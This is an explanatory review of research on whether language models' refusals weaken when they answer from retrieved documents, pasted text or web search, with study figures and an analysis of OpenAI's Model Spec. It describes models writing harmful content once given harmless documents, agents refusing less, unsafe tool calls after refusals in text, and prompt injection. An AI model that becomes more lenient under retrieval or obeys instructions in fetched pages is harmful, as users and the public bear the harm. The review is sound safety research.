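# Do AI refusal policies hold when content comes from retrieval rather than memory?

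## What does it mean for a refusal to hold when the model looks things up?

Language models, the systems behind chatbots like ChatGPT and Claude, decline some requests. A model's refusal policy is the set of requests it should decline, whether the developer wrote them down or the model learned them in training. Developers have done most refusal training and testing in plain chat, where the model answers from what is stored in its weights, called parametric knowledge, or memory for short. But people also use models that work from other text, such as an article the user supplies, passages a search program pulls from a database, or web pages the model fetches itself. A refusal holds if a model that declines a request when working from memory still declines it when it has such text.

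*RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (An, Zhang and Dredze, 2025) gives a simple example of a refusal that did not hold. The researchers asked Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta, to write a speech in which a politician misleads the public about an issue such as climate change or healthcare. The model declined and offered to help with something else. They then repeated the request with five passages from English Wikipedia above it and an instruction to answer only from those passages. The passages were harmless and covered a book about climate change denial, a French weather presenter's quarrel with climatologists, a legislator's policy positions, and public opinion. This time the model wrote a speech saying that the threat of climate change was greatly exaggerated and the science unsettled, and added a note at the end that the whole thing was a fictional illustration.

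A separate program picked the passages here, so the model did not run a search. The speech is also not typical of Llama-3-8B. Across 5,592 harmful questions, 9.2% of its responses were unsafe with documents, up from 0.3% without them.

### How a model learns to refuse

A model first learns to predict text from a large and varied collection, a stage called pretraining. Developers then fine-tune it. People, or another model applying written principles, compare candidate answers, and the training makes the preferred ones more likely. When a request falls under the refusal policy, the preferred answer is a refusal. This process produces a tendency to refuse requests that resemble the training examples, rather than a rule that the model checks before answering. Nobody knows in advance how much a request can differ from those examples and still be refused.

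Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, gave an early and influential account of why safety training might not generalise far enough. Pretraining covers many more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model can be competent in formats where it has never seen an example of a refusal, a problem they called mismatched generalisation. They also described a second problem, competing objectives. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly and to follow instructions as well as to refuse, and either of those aims can conflict with refusing.

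Wei and colleagues were explaining deliberate attacks on that year's models, such as GPT-4, and did not study retrieval, but both ideas carry over fairly well. An and colleagues suspect a mismatch between safety training and prompts that ask the model to synthesise an answer from source documents. Once the model starts to answer, they suggest, it draws on its memory as well as the documents. Yu, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Degradation in AI Agents*, put more weight on competition. Instructions to search the web and summarise the results may lead the model to treat the job as gathering information and neglect the safety judgement. Both groups offer these explanations as hypotheses.

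Anthropic, the developer of Claude, has written on its Alignment Science blog that the vast majority of the data it used to train Claude 4 to be helpful, honest and harmless was ordinary chat with no tool use. The company now attributes Claude's misconduct in staged scenarios where it worked as an agent largely to gaps in its safety training. That misconduct was a different failure from answering a forbidden question, so this is stronger evidence of a gap in training than of an effect on refusals.

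Refusal training on chat examples carries over to retrieval to some extent. Claude-3.5-Sonnet's behaviour hardly changed when An and colleagues gave it documents. In *Before Retrieval Begins*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) fine-tuned models to refuse harmful requests in plain text, without tools, and then tested whether they would still fetch a web page for such requests. In three combinations of model and training recipe that left ordinary tool use intact, the models fetched less often, though some unsafe fetching remained. The effect of refusal training seems to weaken as situations become less like the training examples, at a rate that differs from model to model.

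### One request, four channels

A delivery channel is the route by which a model produces content or an action. Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026) use the term in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* to contrast conversation with tool use, holding the model's weights and the request fixed. Retrieval needs a finer division, which the climate speech can illustrate.

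From memory, the prompt holds an instruction and the question. An and colleagues write this as

r = G(i′ ⊕ q)

where r is the response, G the model, i′ an instruction to rely on its own knowledge, q the user's question, and ⊕ the template that joins them.

With supplied text, a person chooses the source and includes it in the same message as the request. For example, a user might paste in an article about climate change denial and ask for a speech based on it.

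In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a program called a retriever does the choosing. It takes the question, ranks the documents in a collection by relevance and places the best few in the prompt before the model writes anything:

r = G(i ⊕ D<sub>k</sub> ⊕ q)

Here D<sub>k</sub> stands for the top k documents, and i is an instruction to answer from them. An and colleagues set k to five and searched about 20 million Wikipedia passages with BM25, a long-established method that scores documents by the words they share with the query. The model doesn't control the search, so a forbidden question retrieves documents like any other. A RAG prompt can look almost identical to one with pasted text, but the two differ in who picked the passages and how closely they fit the question.

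In a tool call, by contrast, the model has to act. It writes a structured command, outside software runs it, and the result is added to the prompt before the model continues. In the simplest version, the user supplies a web address and the model only has to fetch the page. *Relevance as a Vulnerability* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026), from the same National University of Singapore team, uses this version to compare pasting a stored copy of a web page into the prompt as reference material with letting the model fetch the same copy.

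A search agent also writes its own queries, reads the results and may search again. In *SafeSearch* (Zhan, Budiman-Chan and colleagues, 2025), each round adds the model's reasoning, its query and the returned passages to the context for the next round. The agents could search up to three times, retrieving three documents each time, before giving a final answer.

For any of these comparisons to reveal a failure, the policy must forbid the request in both channels. An and colleagues stipulate this for their questions but concede that it won't always be true, since a model that retrieves from a collection of legal statutes may be right to answer a legal question. Developers' rules also make exceptions for text that the user supplies. Asking for a summary of an article on climate denial is a different request from asking for a speech that spreads climate denial, even with the same article in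 the prompt. The refusal gap, the difference between a model's refusal rates in two channels, is meaningful only if the request is the same in both.

### Where a refusal can happen

With memory, pasted text and one-pass RAG, everything rests on the answer. An agent has more places to stop, the earliest being the moment before it searches at all. Nawal and colleagues, in *Before Retrieval Begins*, call this decision tool admission, and they show why counting it alone misleads. A harmful response can arrive by two paths:

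P(harm) = P(call) × P(harm | call) + P(no call) × P(harm | no call)

The first product covers answers written after fetching the page, and the second covers answers from memory. Mistral-7B, a small open model, gave harmful responses to 67.2% of harmful requests but fetched the page for only 7.8%, so it mostly answered from memory. Scoring only the fetched cases would miss most of its harmful responses and make it look much safer than it is. Llama-3.1-8B fetched the page for 70.3% of requests and gave no harmful responses when it did not fetch.

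The model can next avoid harm when it writes the query, by searching for something acceptable in place of the forbidden question. In *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning*, Yang, Padarha and colleagues (2025) show a search-trained Qwen model responding to a request about money laundering by looking up the consequences of the crime. This is arguably better than a flat refusal, since the user learns something. They score the query separately from the refusal and from the safety of the whole response, which is sensible because a model may decline in words and still send a harmful search.

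After retrieving pages, an agent can drop the line of enquiry, search elsewhere, or drift toward a harmful answer. Zhan and colleagues illustrate this drift with an example, not a transcript, in which someone asks how to track a person's location without consent. The model without search refuses. The search agent retrieves court cases, which are legitimate sources, and then works their details into a summary that someone could use for tracking. A check on the query alone would miss this risk.

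Finally, the model can refuse in its answer, which is the familiar form of refusal. It can decline the harmful part of a request and still be useful. Zhan and colleagues, for example, give credit for answers that supply legal context or safer alternatives without operational detail.

Some tools can send messages or make payments as well as read content. As Rodríguez and colleagues point out, a refusal in conversation communicates that an action should not happen, but with tools it must also keep the model from issuing the command. In the experiments of *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026), models refused unsafe requests in text but made the tool call anyway.

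### Less refusal, more harm, more help

Suppose a study finds that a model refuses less once retrieval is on. Researchers would need one further measurement to tell whether the answers have become more harmful, and another to tell whether the documents gave the user something the model could not have supplied from memory.

Refusal rates are easy to collect, but readers can easily infer too much from them. Many come from a judge, a model or rule that scores outputs, and the crudest judges only check for typical refusal phrases. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) warns that a low rate on its own keyword-based measure indicates less explicit refusal, not a matching number of successful harmful answers. A response can contain none of the typical phrases and still be evasive or useless.

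A model can also look safe because it reads retrieved documents poorly. Gemma-7B, a Google model, looked safe with and without documents in tests by An and colleagues, but much of that apparent safety came from poor reading comprehension. When they gave it harmless questions whose answers were in the retrieved passages, it refused 22.2% of them, usually because it wrongly concluded that the passages held nothing relevant.

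Yu and colleagues measured refusal and harmfulness separately, and the two did not always change together. On 200 unsafe prompts, Llama 3.2 refused 98% of the time from memory and 88% as a web agent, while its average safety score fell only from 4.96 to 4.88 out of 5, well within the margin of error. On a different set of prompts, made up of harmful web tasks, Qwen2.5's refusal rate fell from 90% to 67% and its safety score from 4.82 to 3.75. Both models became more willing to answer, but only Qwen2.5's answers became much worse, a difference that the refusal rates alone would not show.

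Graded scores like these also capture partial compliance, which a safe-or-unsafe label hides. Nawal and colleagues chose a five-point scale for *Relevance as a Vulnerability* because retrieval often leads to partial compliance.

Whether retrieval adds help is the hardest of the three to establish. The climate speech suggests it may add very little. Many of the speech's points appear nowhere in the five passages, and some of the others turn an explanation of why people deny climate change into arguments for denying it. The model could presumably have written something similar from memory, but the documents changed its willingness to do so. This pattern was common in the study. An and colleagues found that 94.7% of the retrieved sets contained no harmful answer to the question, and that 81.8% of Llama-3-8B's unsafe responses under RAG came from such sets.

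*RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026) tests this more cleanly by separating four retrieval conditions, including one that supplies documents that are on topic but lack the answer. One of the five models tested, Qwen-2.5-7B, gave more harmful responses with those documents than with no retrieval. This fits the idea that relevant text can bring out what a model already holds in memory, but a result from one model is weak evidence for a general claim.

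To show that retrieval adds something new, a researcher would have to know what the model could have said from memory if it hadn't refused. One way to find out is to put the same question to a version of the model with its refusals removed. Yu and colleagues included such "uncensored" versions of their open models, but used them to measure how far refusal had fallen, not to compare how useful the answers were. If retrieval mainly gets the model to say what it already knows, that knowledge limits the harm. If retrieval supplies missing facts, that limit no longer applies, and a small model with a good search engine could give the kind of help that otherwise takes a much larger one.

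### Ordinary pages and open requests

Much of the research on retrieval safety concerns text planted by outsiders, meaning people who are neither the user nor the developer. In document poisoning, an attacker adds harmful or false material to the collection that the retriever searches. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a page or file so that a model reading it will follow them instead of the user's. The natural defences are to keep such text out or to stop the model from obeying it.

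Neither defence can do much here, because the Wikipedia passages behind the climate speech contained no planted text or hidden instructions. In *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, Nawal and colleagues also used authentic, unmodified web pages, some of which argued against the behaviour the user was asking about. Ordinary pages can contain dangerous material. An and colleagues judged that 5.3% of their retrieved sets held a harmful answer, mostly histories of famous malware, but editors had put that material there to inform readers.

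The requests that matter here are also openly worded, unlike jailbreaks, which disguise a forbidden request or wrap it in instructions designed to prevent a refusal. Studies sometimes mix the two. One of the three test sets that Zhan and colleagues used consists of adversarial prompts, and on it Qwen-2.5-7B produced harmful output 81.7% of the time without search and 83.9% of the time as a search agent. When a model refuses so rarely without search, retrieval can't reduce its refusals much further, so the results on plain requests are better evidence of retrieval's effect.

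## What do developers' written rules say about quoted and retrieved text?

Whether a refusal gap is a failure depends on what the developer intended. A developer might want a model to translate a leaflet that a user pastes in but refuse to write a similar one.

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has published detailed rules on quoted and retrieved text in its Model Spec, a long public document about how its models should behave. In the October edition, OpenAI (2025) acknowledges that its production models do not yet fully match the Spec, so a tester can use it as a standard but can't assume that any model meets it. The clauses described here have the October 2025 wording, but OpenAI has revised the document since, most recently in October 2026.

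### Three classes of content

OpenAI divides the content that a model should not normally produce into three classes.

| Class | Main contents | May the model produce it for a good purpose, such as education? | May the model rework it if the user supplies it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Sexual content involving minors | No | No |
| Restricted | Information hazards (detailed, usable steps for dangerous or illegal activities) and sensitive personal data | No | Yes |
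| Sensitive | Erotica and gore, with extremist and hateful material under the same heading | Yes, in a suitable context | Yes |

The restricted class matters most for retrieval, because it covers the technical material that people worry a search engine might return. Its rules apply whatever the user's purpose, so a historian and a would-be manufacturer should both get a general account of an illegal drug and its dangers, without quantities or a procedure.

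Whether an answer may quote sensitive material depends largely on how it frames the quotation. In one of the Spec's examples, a user asks for a sample of extremist propaganda and an explanation of why it does harm. The approved answer gives a short quotation, labels it as propaganda and criticises it. OpenAI marks an answer that gives the same quotation without criticism as a violation.

### The exception for text the user supplies

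OpenAI tells its models to translate, summarise, classify or otherwise transform text that the user has put directly into the conversation, even if the output would otherwise count as restricted or sensitive. For example, if a user uploads an alumni directory and asks for a spreadsheet of names, class years and phone numbers, the model should make the spreadsheet, although it should refuse to look up a stranger's private number online.

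The output may contain only what was in the input. The model must not add forbidden material, fill in missing parts, make dangerous details more precise or correct instructions meant for harmful use. Citing a good purpose, such as research, doesn't widen the exception. The exception covers only information, so a model can't carry out a forbidden action just because the user called it a translation.

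OpenAI defends the exception by arguing that it adds little harm. Someone who pastes in a text already has it, and ordinary software can translate it, reformat it or check its spelling. Some people also need this work done, such as moderators who have to classify abusive posts.

The argument is convincing for reformatting but weaker for paraphrase. A person with garbled instructions may not be able to use them, and a clean paraphrase could make them usable. OpenAI bars models from clarifying harmful instructions, presumably for this reason. But it also lists grammar correction among the permitted tasks, and correcting the grammar of a badly written procedure may also clarify it.

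OpenAI also treats forbidden content in a foreign language or in cipher as if the model had given it openly, which fits a little awkwardly with the exception for text the user supplies. Whether a model may produce forbidden content in German therefore depends on who supplied the content. The model may translate a forbidden text into German for a user who provides it, but it must not answer a forbidden question in German.

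### Does a fetched page count as user-supplied?

Under the Spec, a model may transform only what the user includes directly, and may not use a web address, title or reference from the user to retrieve disallowed content. If a user gives the address of a restricted page and asks for a translation, the model may not fetch the page. The rule seems to apply to search agents too, since a page that the model found with its own query is even further from anything the user included, though OpenAI does not mention self-directed search in the clause.

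The restriction applies only to disallowed content, so models can still summarise ordinary pages. The allowances for education, news and history do not depend on where the text came from, so they can also cover sensitive material in a fetched page.

This is stricter than OpenAI's own reasoning would suggest, since a user who knows a public page's address has access to it in nearly the same sense as someone who has copied it. OpenAI gives no separate reason for the clause. One possible reason is that a user who pastes a text already has it, whereas a user who gives only a title may just have heard of it, so a model that finds the text is helping the user obtain it.

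RAG is harder to classify because the developer's program puts the passages in the prompt. OpenAI notes that "user" in the Spec is sometimes shorthand for "user or developer". If it includes the developer here, a company that connects its archive to a chatbot has supplied the archive, and the chatbot may rework anything in it. If "user" means only the person asking, that person has supplied nothing and may never have seen the archive, so the argument that the user already has the text fails.

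The strict reading fits the rationale better, but a model may not be able to apply it, because retrieved passages can look the same as pasted ones. OpenAI also points out that a model running inside another company's application cannot determine whether there is an end user separate from the developer.

On either reading, the exception covers reworking a text, not answering a forbidden question because a text is supplied with it. It would not cover the harmful questions that An and colleagues asked with documents attached, since those prompts called for answers. If OpenAI's rules forbid answering such a question from memory, they also forbid answering it with documents.

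ChatGPT's search feature adds a filter outside the model. OpenAI's *Transparency and content moderation* says the company might not link to or surface some sites with illegal, harmful or sensitive content, such as exposed personal data or instructions for violence. Because the model can't repeat pages it never receives, a safe answer from ChatGPT with search may be partly due to this filter as well as the model's refusal training.

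### Authority to give instructions

OpenAI has a separate rule about whose instructions a model should follow, which readers can easily mistake for a rule about content. It ranks instructions from highest to lowest authority: root rules, which nobody can override; system messages from OpenAI; developer instructions; user instructions; and guidelines, which context can override. Tool outputs, file attachments and quoted text have no authority by default. If a web page contains an instruction for language models to add a certain link to their answers, the model should treat it as a fact about the page and carry on with the user's task.

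OpenAI softened this slightly in October 2025. According to its *Model Release Notes*, models may treat a relevant tool output as having implicit authority when that fits what the user wants and avoids unintended side effects. For instance, a coding assistant should normally follow the instruction file in the project it is working on, but it should still not trust a random web page.

None of this determines what the model may repeat. A page of steps for a dangerous procedure, written for human readers, contains no instructions for the model, so a model can follow the authority rule perfectly and still copy the steps into its answer. Whether it may do so depends on the content classes. The alumni directory, as an attachment, also has no authority over the model, yet the model is allowed to reproduce what is in it.

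The ranking does help in one respect, because OpenAI tells its models not to let lower-ranked content influence how they interpret higher-ranked principles, even when that content makes a moral or logical argument. Retrieved documents are at the bottom of the ranking and the rule on information hazards is at the top, so a document should not make a model more lenient about what counts as a hazard. This comes close to a written requirement that refusals hold under retrieval. However, the clause's examples suggest that OpenAI had deliberate manipulation in mind, and they don't include an innocent encyclopedia article that happens to have the same effect.

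### What has changed since February 2025

In the February edition, OpenAI (2025) used the same three classes. It allowed models to transform restricted content but not prohibited content, and it used the same words to rule out retrieval through links. In the October edition, OpenAI kept all of this, renamed the top rank from "platform" to "root", and placed it above system messages. It also added the propaganda example and said that any discussion of extremist or hateful material should be objective.

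A change in the style of refusals matters more to anyone who measures them. In February, OpenAI's approved reply to a request for bomb-building steps was a one-line apology. By October, the model was supposed to decline and then offer to discuss general engineering processes from safe fields. OpenAI calls this broader shift safe completion. A judge that counts any helpful content as compliance could score such an answer as a failure even though it is what the developer wanted.

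The later changes appear to have left the exception unchanged, although the evidence is indirect. OpenAI summarised its updates of December 2025 and August 2026 as mainly new principles for teenagers and guidance on matters such as false premises, and did not mention transformation. A larger revision on 29 October 2026 reorganised the guidance around five values, including minimising harm, according to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) says this value involves firm safety boundaries and attention to the foreseeable consequences of what a model does. A new subsection covers how a model should use conversations, memories and other context to interpret what people intend.

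The writer Zvi Mowshowitz compared the old and new texts in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) and found them philosophically and practically similar. The transformation exception has probably survived, but general similarity can't confirm the wording of a single clause.

### Does it matter that the information is public?

Anthropic's main public document for Claude, *Claude's Constitution* (2026), relies less on classes and sets out the values the company wants Claude to have. Anthropic's announcement, *Claude's new constitution*, says the document explains those values and the reasons for them in detail, and gives advice on difficult trade-offs, including the protection of sensitive information. If a model is supposed to weigh reasons in this way, the free availability of a text would naturally be one consideration among several, and would not unlock a category of content as possession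 of a text does under OpenAI's exception. An outsider would also find it harder to tell from such a document whether Anthropic intended a particular difference between channels.

The case for giving weight to availability is easiest to see if one writes down the harm that a model's help adds:

added harm = severity × [P(harm | model helps) − P(harm | model refuses)]

The second probability covers everything the user might do without the model, such as reading the page directly. The easier the information is to find, the higher that probability and the smaller the difference. Refusing to repeat something from the first page of search results protects almost nobody and is unhelpful to everyone who asked for an ordinary reason.

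But some public facts are harder to find than others. One may be in a popular encyclopedia and another in the appendix of an old thesis. That a page exists is fairly weak evidence that a particular user would have found it, understood it and trusted it over pages that got the matter wrong.

OpenAI doesn't accept public availability as a general defence either. It says its models should withhold private information about people even when that information is online. They should also refuse to calculate the volume of a sphere for a user who says the sphere is a bomb they are building, although the formula is in school textbooks. OpenAI's reason is that helping would implicitly endorse the plan, regardless of how much harm the calculation adds.

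The argument from assembly is about the work a model does on public facts. A search agent picks out relevant sources, drops the unreliable ones, puts the remaining facts in order and explains the difficult parts. The result may be a collection that doesn't exist anywhere else, even if each fact in it is easy to find. If the hard part of a dangerous project is knowing which facts matter and how they fit together, the model's help could substantially raise the first probability in the formula.

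One objection is that selecting, ordering and explaining sources is also what makes a research assistant useful. A literature review on vaccine storage does all three, so assembly alone can't be a reason to refuse. Assembly might also add little for an expert, who could do it without help, or for a novice, who might fail at the practical stage however good the instructions were. How much it adds is an empirical question, and the answer surely varies by field.

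The arguments from availability and assembly are compatible, because the first is about the individual facts and the second is about the work done on them. The disagreement is mostly about how to estimate the two probabilities, and an error matters more when the possible harm is more severe. A rough estimate is enough for a minor offence. But for a weapon that could kill thousands, even a slight increase in probability adds a lot of expected harm, so the information must be almost completely available already before that justifies an answer.

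### Four cases

A difference between channels is intended if a written rule makes the channel, or something that goes with it such as possession of the text, a reason to answer differently. It is unintended if the same rule covers both channels but the model is more lenient or stricter in one than in the other.

OpenAI also accepts some inconsistency that comes from how a request is framed, not from the channel. A model should refuse to give tips on getting away with shoplifting but should tell a shopkeeper which methods to look out for, even though a thief could use that answer. OpenAI admits that this is not ideal and treats such use as misuse by the person. A researcher who changes both the framing and the channel of a request could mistake the effect of the framing for an effect of retrieval.

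OpenAI intends its models to faithfully translate a threatening message that a user pastes in, even though they would refuse to write one. Someone who receives a threat in a language they can't read already has the whole text, could use any translation program, and may need to know what it says to stay safe. If the user says they plan to send the message to somebody, the model should refuse, because the rule against facilitating illegal behaviour applies wherever the text came from. When the purpose is unclear, OpenAI wants models to assume good intentions and not question the user about them, so some people who mean to send a threat will get their translation.

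If a user links to an extremist manifesto and asks for a summary, the transformation exception doesn't apply, because it doesn't cover fetched text, but the allowance for factual and critical discussion does. The model can explain what the manifesto claims, quote a phrase with clear attribution and put it in context. The user could get a full translation by pasting the manifesto, but probably not by linking to it. The better reason for this difference is that a model that fetches propaganda and reproduces it on request helps to distribute it. The manifesto's availability gives little reason to treat the two cases so differently, and concerns about assembling information don't apply to a single document.

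A public hazard warning, such as an official notice about household products that people should not mix, is a much easier case. Its publishers want everyone to read it, and a refusal could leave someone in danger. OpenAI commits to giving people easy access to trustworthy safety-critical information in its consumer products. Such a warning names a danger without setting out a procedure, so it isn't an information hazard in OpenAI's sense. The source should make no difference, so if a model gives the warning from memory but declines to quote it from a fetched page, that is a wrongful refusal (declining a request the policy allows).

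The hardest case is when a user asks a search agent to collect technical details about a dangerous process from many public papers and combine them into one procedure. The user has none of the papers, and the agent selects and reconciles the details. The result would be the kind of detailed instructions that the restricted class covers, with no exception for research. The model should refuse, just as it should when answering from memory. A model that refuses in chat but complies as an agent has an unintended gap.

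Pasting all the papers into the prompt might not change the answer. The user would then be supplying the individual facts, but the model would still be adding missing parts by putting those facts in working order and resolving their contradictions. A user who asked for a separate summary of each pasted paper would have a stronger claim to the exception. OpenAI doesn't specify how many summaries, or how much comparison between them, would amount to a new procedure.

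## How much does refusal weaken when retrieval is switched on?

Most work on this question starts from two 2025 studies, one that An and colleagues presented at a computational linguistics conference in April and one that Yu and colleagues first posted in May. Both tested models that are now old. The eleven models in the April study include Gemma-7B, Llama-3-8B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all from the first half of 2024. The May study tested five small models: Mistral-7B (version 0.3) and GPT-4o-mini from mid-2024, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama 3.2-3B from September 2024, and Gemma 3-4B from March 2025.

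### Eleven models with and without Wikipedia

An and colleagues put 5,592 questions to eleven models in two settings. This produced about 123,000 answers, so they used an automated judge to label each one safe or unsafe. Their percentages are therefore shares of unsafe answers, not refusal rates, and an evasive answer can count as safe.

With retrieval switched on, Llama-3-8B's unsafe answers rose from 0.3% to 9.2%, or from about 17 to about 515. Even if all 17 original failures recurred, the model gave unsafe answers to about 500 questions that it had handled safely from memory. With this many questions, the sampling error is less than one percentage point. More than 90% of the model's answers were still safe, but a company whose chatbot receives many harmful requests would notice a thirtyfold increase in failures.

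Most of the eleven models became less safe when given documents, but by very different amounts, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet hardly changed. A developer therefore can't assume that the drop measured in one model will be the same in another.

The two prompts also contained different instructions, so the 9.2% measures the overall effect of switching to RAG. Someone deploying such a system needs to know that effect, but the figure doesn't isolate the effect of the documents.

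### Unsafe answers after safe documents

In the study's best-known result, 81.8% of Llama-3-8B's unsafe answers followed retrieved document sets that were safe, meaning they contained no harmful answer. But 94.7% of all retrieved sets were safe in this sense, so they would account for most unsafe answers almost regardless of their effect. The 81.8% figure therefore doesn't show that safe documents are more dangerous than harmful ones.

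The useful quantity is the probability of an unsafe answer given the type of document, which Bayes' rule gives from the published figures:

P(unsafe | safe documents) = P(safe documents | unsafe) × P(unsafe) / P(safe documents)

= 0.818 × 0.092 / 0.947 ≈ 7.9%

P(unsafe | harmful documents) = 0.182 × 0.092 / 0.053 ≈ 31.6%

About 420 of the roughly 5,300 questions that retrieved safe sets led to unsafe answers, compared with about 95 of the roughly 300 that retrieved harmful sets. Unsafe answers were about four times as likely when the retrieved set was harmful.

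The 7.9% rate with safe documents is surprising because, when the model answered the same questions from memory, the rate can't have been much above 0.3%, even if all 17 original failures fell among them. Switching to RAG with safe documents therefore raised the rate about 25 times. Even if a perfect filter removed every harmful passage from the document collection, the overall rate would fall only from 9.2% to about 7.9%, assuming the affected questions then behaved like the rest.

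Labelling errors could explain part of this effect, but probably not all of it. Some of the "safe" document sets may have contained a harmful answer that the labelling missed. If those sets led to unsafe answers as often as the known harmful ones, about a quarter of the "safe" sets would have to be mislabelled to account for all 420 unsafe answers, which seems too many.

*RAG-Safety-Bench*, published in September 2026, offers a better objection. When given on-topic passages that didn't contain the answer, all the models except Qwen-2.5-7B stayed close to or below their rates without retrieval, though Phi-4-14B was slightly higher. Llama-3.1-8B, the immediate successor to the model in the original finding, showed no increase.

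The two studies used different kinds of requests, which may explain much of the difference in their results. The 2026 researchers built their questions around specific facts in Wikipedia articles and left out requests to generate harmful content. A model that lacks the fact can say that the passages don't cover the question, and many did. A misleading speech doesn't depend on a particular fact, so a model can write one with whatever passages it has. If this explanation is right, safe documents are a greater risk for writing tasks than for factual questions, but neither study compared the two directly.

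### Safety that comes from poor reading

A model gives a harmful answer from documents only if it is willing to answer and able to put an answer together:

P(harmful answer) = P(willing) × P(able | willing)

If a model complies with 30% of harmful requests but can produce a harmful answer in only a fifth of those cases, it gives harmful answers to 6% of requests. A model that complies with only 6% but can always produce the answer has the same rate, so a table of unsafe answers would not distinguish the two. Reading retrieved text better would make only the first model more dangerous.

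Gemma-7B did well in the study by An and colleagues partly because it read the passages poorly and failed to find answers in them. A judge that only checks for unsafe content can't distinguish that failure from a refusal.

Later Gemma models were much better at answering from passages but appeared less safe. In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, Gemma-3-12B answered 90.1% of harmless questions correctly when one of its passages contained the answer. For harmful questions, it gave the correct answer 25.7% of the time from memory and 74.9% when a passage contained the answer. Google trained the older and newer models differently, so this comparison can't show that better use of passages caused the drop in apparent safety. Still, a buyer who upgraded could not have relied on the older model's apparent safety.

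The same researchers also separated safety refusals from refusals for lack of information. They asked Phi-4-14B, a Microsoft model, about causing fatal car accidents. Without documents, it declined and called the subject inappropriate. Given unrelated passages about gardening, it said they didn't mention the subject. Both answers are safe, but the second gives no reason to expect the model to refuse when it retrieves a relevant passage. Refusals for lack of information generally became more common as the passages became less relevant, so a system with a poor search engine can look safer than it is.

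Models that did better on harmless questions tended to give fewer correct answers to harmful ones, the opposite of what the researchers expected. The correlation was −0.70, but with only five models, this could easily be chance. All five answered between 82% and 92% of the harmless questions correctly when a passage held the answer, so poor reading can't explain the differences in their answers to harmful questions.

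### Wikipedia agents and web agents

Yu and colleagues compared each model without retrieval to an agent that could search Wikipedia and to two agents that could search the open web. They built the agents with two open-source toolkits, Agno and AutoGen, which supply the instructions and code for using tools. For the four models with downloadable weights, they also tested a version edited to remove its tendency to refuse, without retrieval.

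The researchers used requests from four datasets. BBQ contains questions about stereotypes, which they shortened so that a search engine could handle them. The AIR-Bench items concern discrimination. XSTest supplied 200 openly unsafe prompts, and SafeArena supplied 250 harmful web tasks, such as spreading misinformation. An evaluation model called Prometheus scored the answers. It agreed fairly well with human raters on what counted as a refusal, with a kappa of 0.79 (0 is agreement no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

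The table gives refusal rates in per cent with 95% intervals.

| Requests | Model | No retrieval | Wikipedia agent | Web agent (Agno) | Web agent (AutoGen) | Refusal removed, no retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ | Qwen2.5 | 90 ± 6 | 79 ± 9 | 58 ± 11 | 79 ± 9 | 13 ± 8 |
| | Llama 3.2 | 80 ± 5 | 50 ± 7 | 46 ± 7 | 45 ± 7 | 74 ± 6 |
| | Gemma 3 | 96 ± 3 | 52 ± 7 | 53 ± 7 | 46 ± 7 | 75 ± 6 |
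| | Mistral | 95 ± 4 | 84 ± 6 | 78 ± 7 | 83 ± 6 | 93 ± 4 |
| | GPT-4o-mini | 91 ± 4 | 84 ± 5 | 79 ± 6 | 70 ± 7 | – |
| AIR-Bench | Qwen2.5 | 79 ± 6 | 58 ± 7 | 43 ± 7 | 51 ± 7 | 16 ± 5 |
| | Llama 3.2 | 75 ± 5 | 43 ± 6 | 39 ± 6 | 40 ± 6 | 47 ± 6 |
| | Gemma 3 | 95 ± 3 | 63 ± 6 | 71 ± 6 | 58 ± 6 | 37 ± 6 |
| | Mistral | 62 ± 7 | 46 ± 7 | 51 ± 7 | 42 ± 7 | 47 ± 7 |
| | GPT-4o-mini | 65 ± 6 | 56 ± 6 | 58 ± 6 | 58 ± 6 | – |
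| XSTest | Qwen2.5 | 96 ± 3 | 68 ± 9 | 55 ± 9 | 82 ± 7 | 6 ± 4 |
| | Llama 3.2 | 98 ± 2 | 86 ± 5 | 88 ± 5 | 88 ± 5 | 79 ± 6 |
| | Gemma 3 | 98 ± 2 | 79 ± 7 | 78 ± 8 | 83 ± 7 | 75 ± 8 |
| | Mistral | 95 ± 4 | 81 ± 8 | 79 ± 9 | 78 ± 9 | 47 ± 11 |
| | GPT-4o-mini | 96 ± 3 | 85 ± 6 | 89 ± 5 | 85 ± 6 | – |
| SafeArena | Qwen2.5 | 90 ± 8 | 62 ± 12 | 67 ± 12 | 72 ± 12 | 10 ± 4 |
| | Llama 3.2 | 82 ± 6 | 65 ± 8 | 62 ± 8 | 61 ± 8 | 58 ± 8 |
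| | Gemma 3 | 88 ± 6 | 63 ± 8 | 61 ± 8 | 57 ± 8 | 24 ± 7 |
| | Mistral | 86 ± 8 | 57 ± 11 | 57 ± 11 | 47 ± 11 | 46 ± 11 |
| | GPT-4o-mini | 75 ± 8 | 68 ± 9 | 57 ± 10 | 63 ± 9 | – |

In all 60 comparisons, the agent refused less often than the same model without retrieval, by 7 to 50 percentage points. A few of these drops could be due to chance, such as GPT-4o-mini's on AIR-Bench, where the intervals overlap, but chance is unlikely to explain a drop in every comparison.

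Turning retrieval on lowered refusal much more than widening it from Wikipedia to the open web did. Averaged over the five models, refusal on XSTest fell from 97% to 80% with Wikipedia and to 78% or 83% with the web, depending on the toolkit. On SafeArena it fell from 84% to 63% with Wikipedia and to about 60% with the web. On these two sets, moving from Wikipedia to the web didn't always lower refusal, although Yu and colleagues describe safety as getting worse as access broadens.

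A Llama 3.2 agent showed most of the drop in refusal and safety after retrieving one Wikipedia document with one query. Letting it search four times, with ten documents each time, lowered both only slightly further.

The answers also became more harmful, though less so than the refusal rates suggest. On a five-point scale where 5 is safest, the Agno web agents averaged 4.58 on XSTest, down from 4.91 without retrieval, and 3.81 on SafeArena, down from 4.54. On 250 harmless prompts, a Llama 3.2 web agent scored about the same as the plain model, so retrieval did not make its ordinary answers worse.

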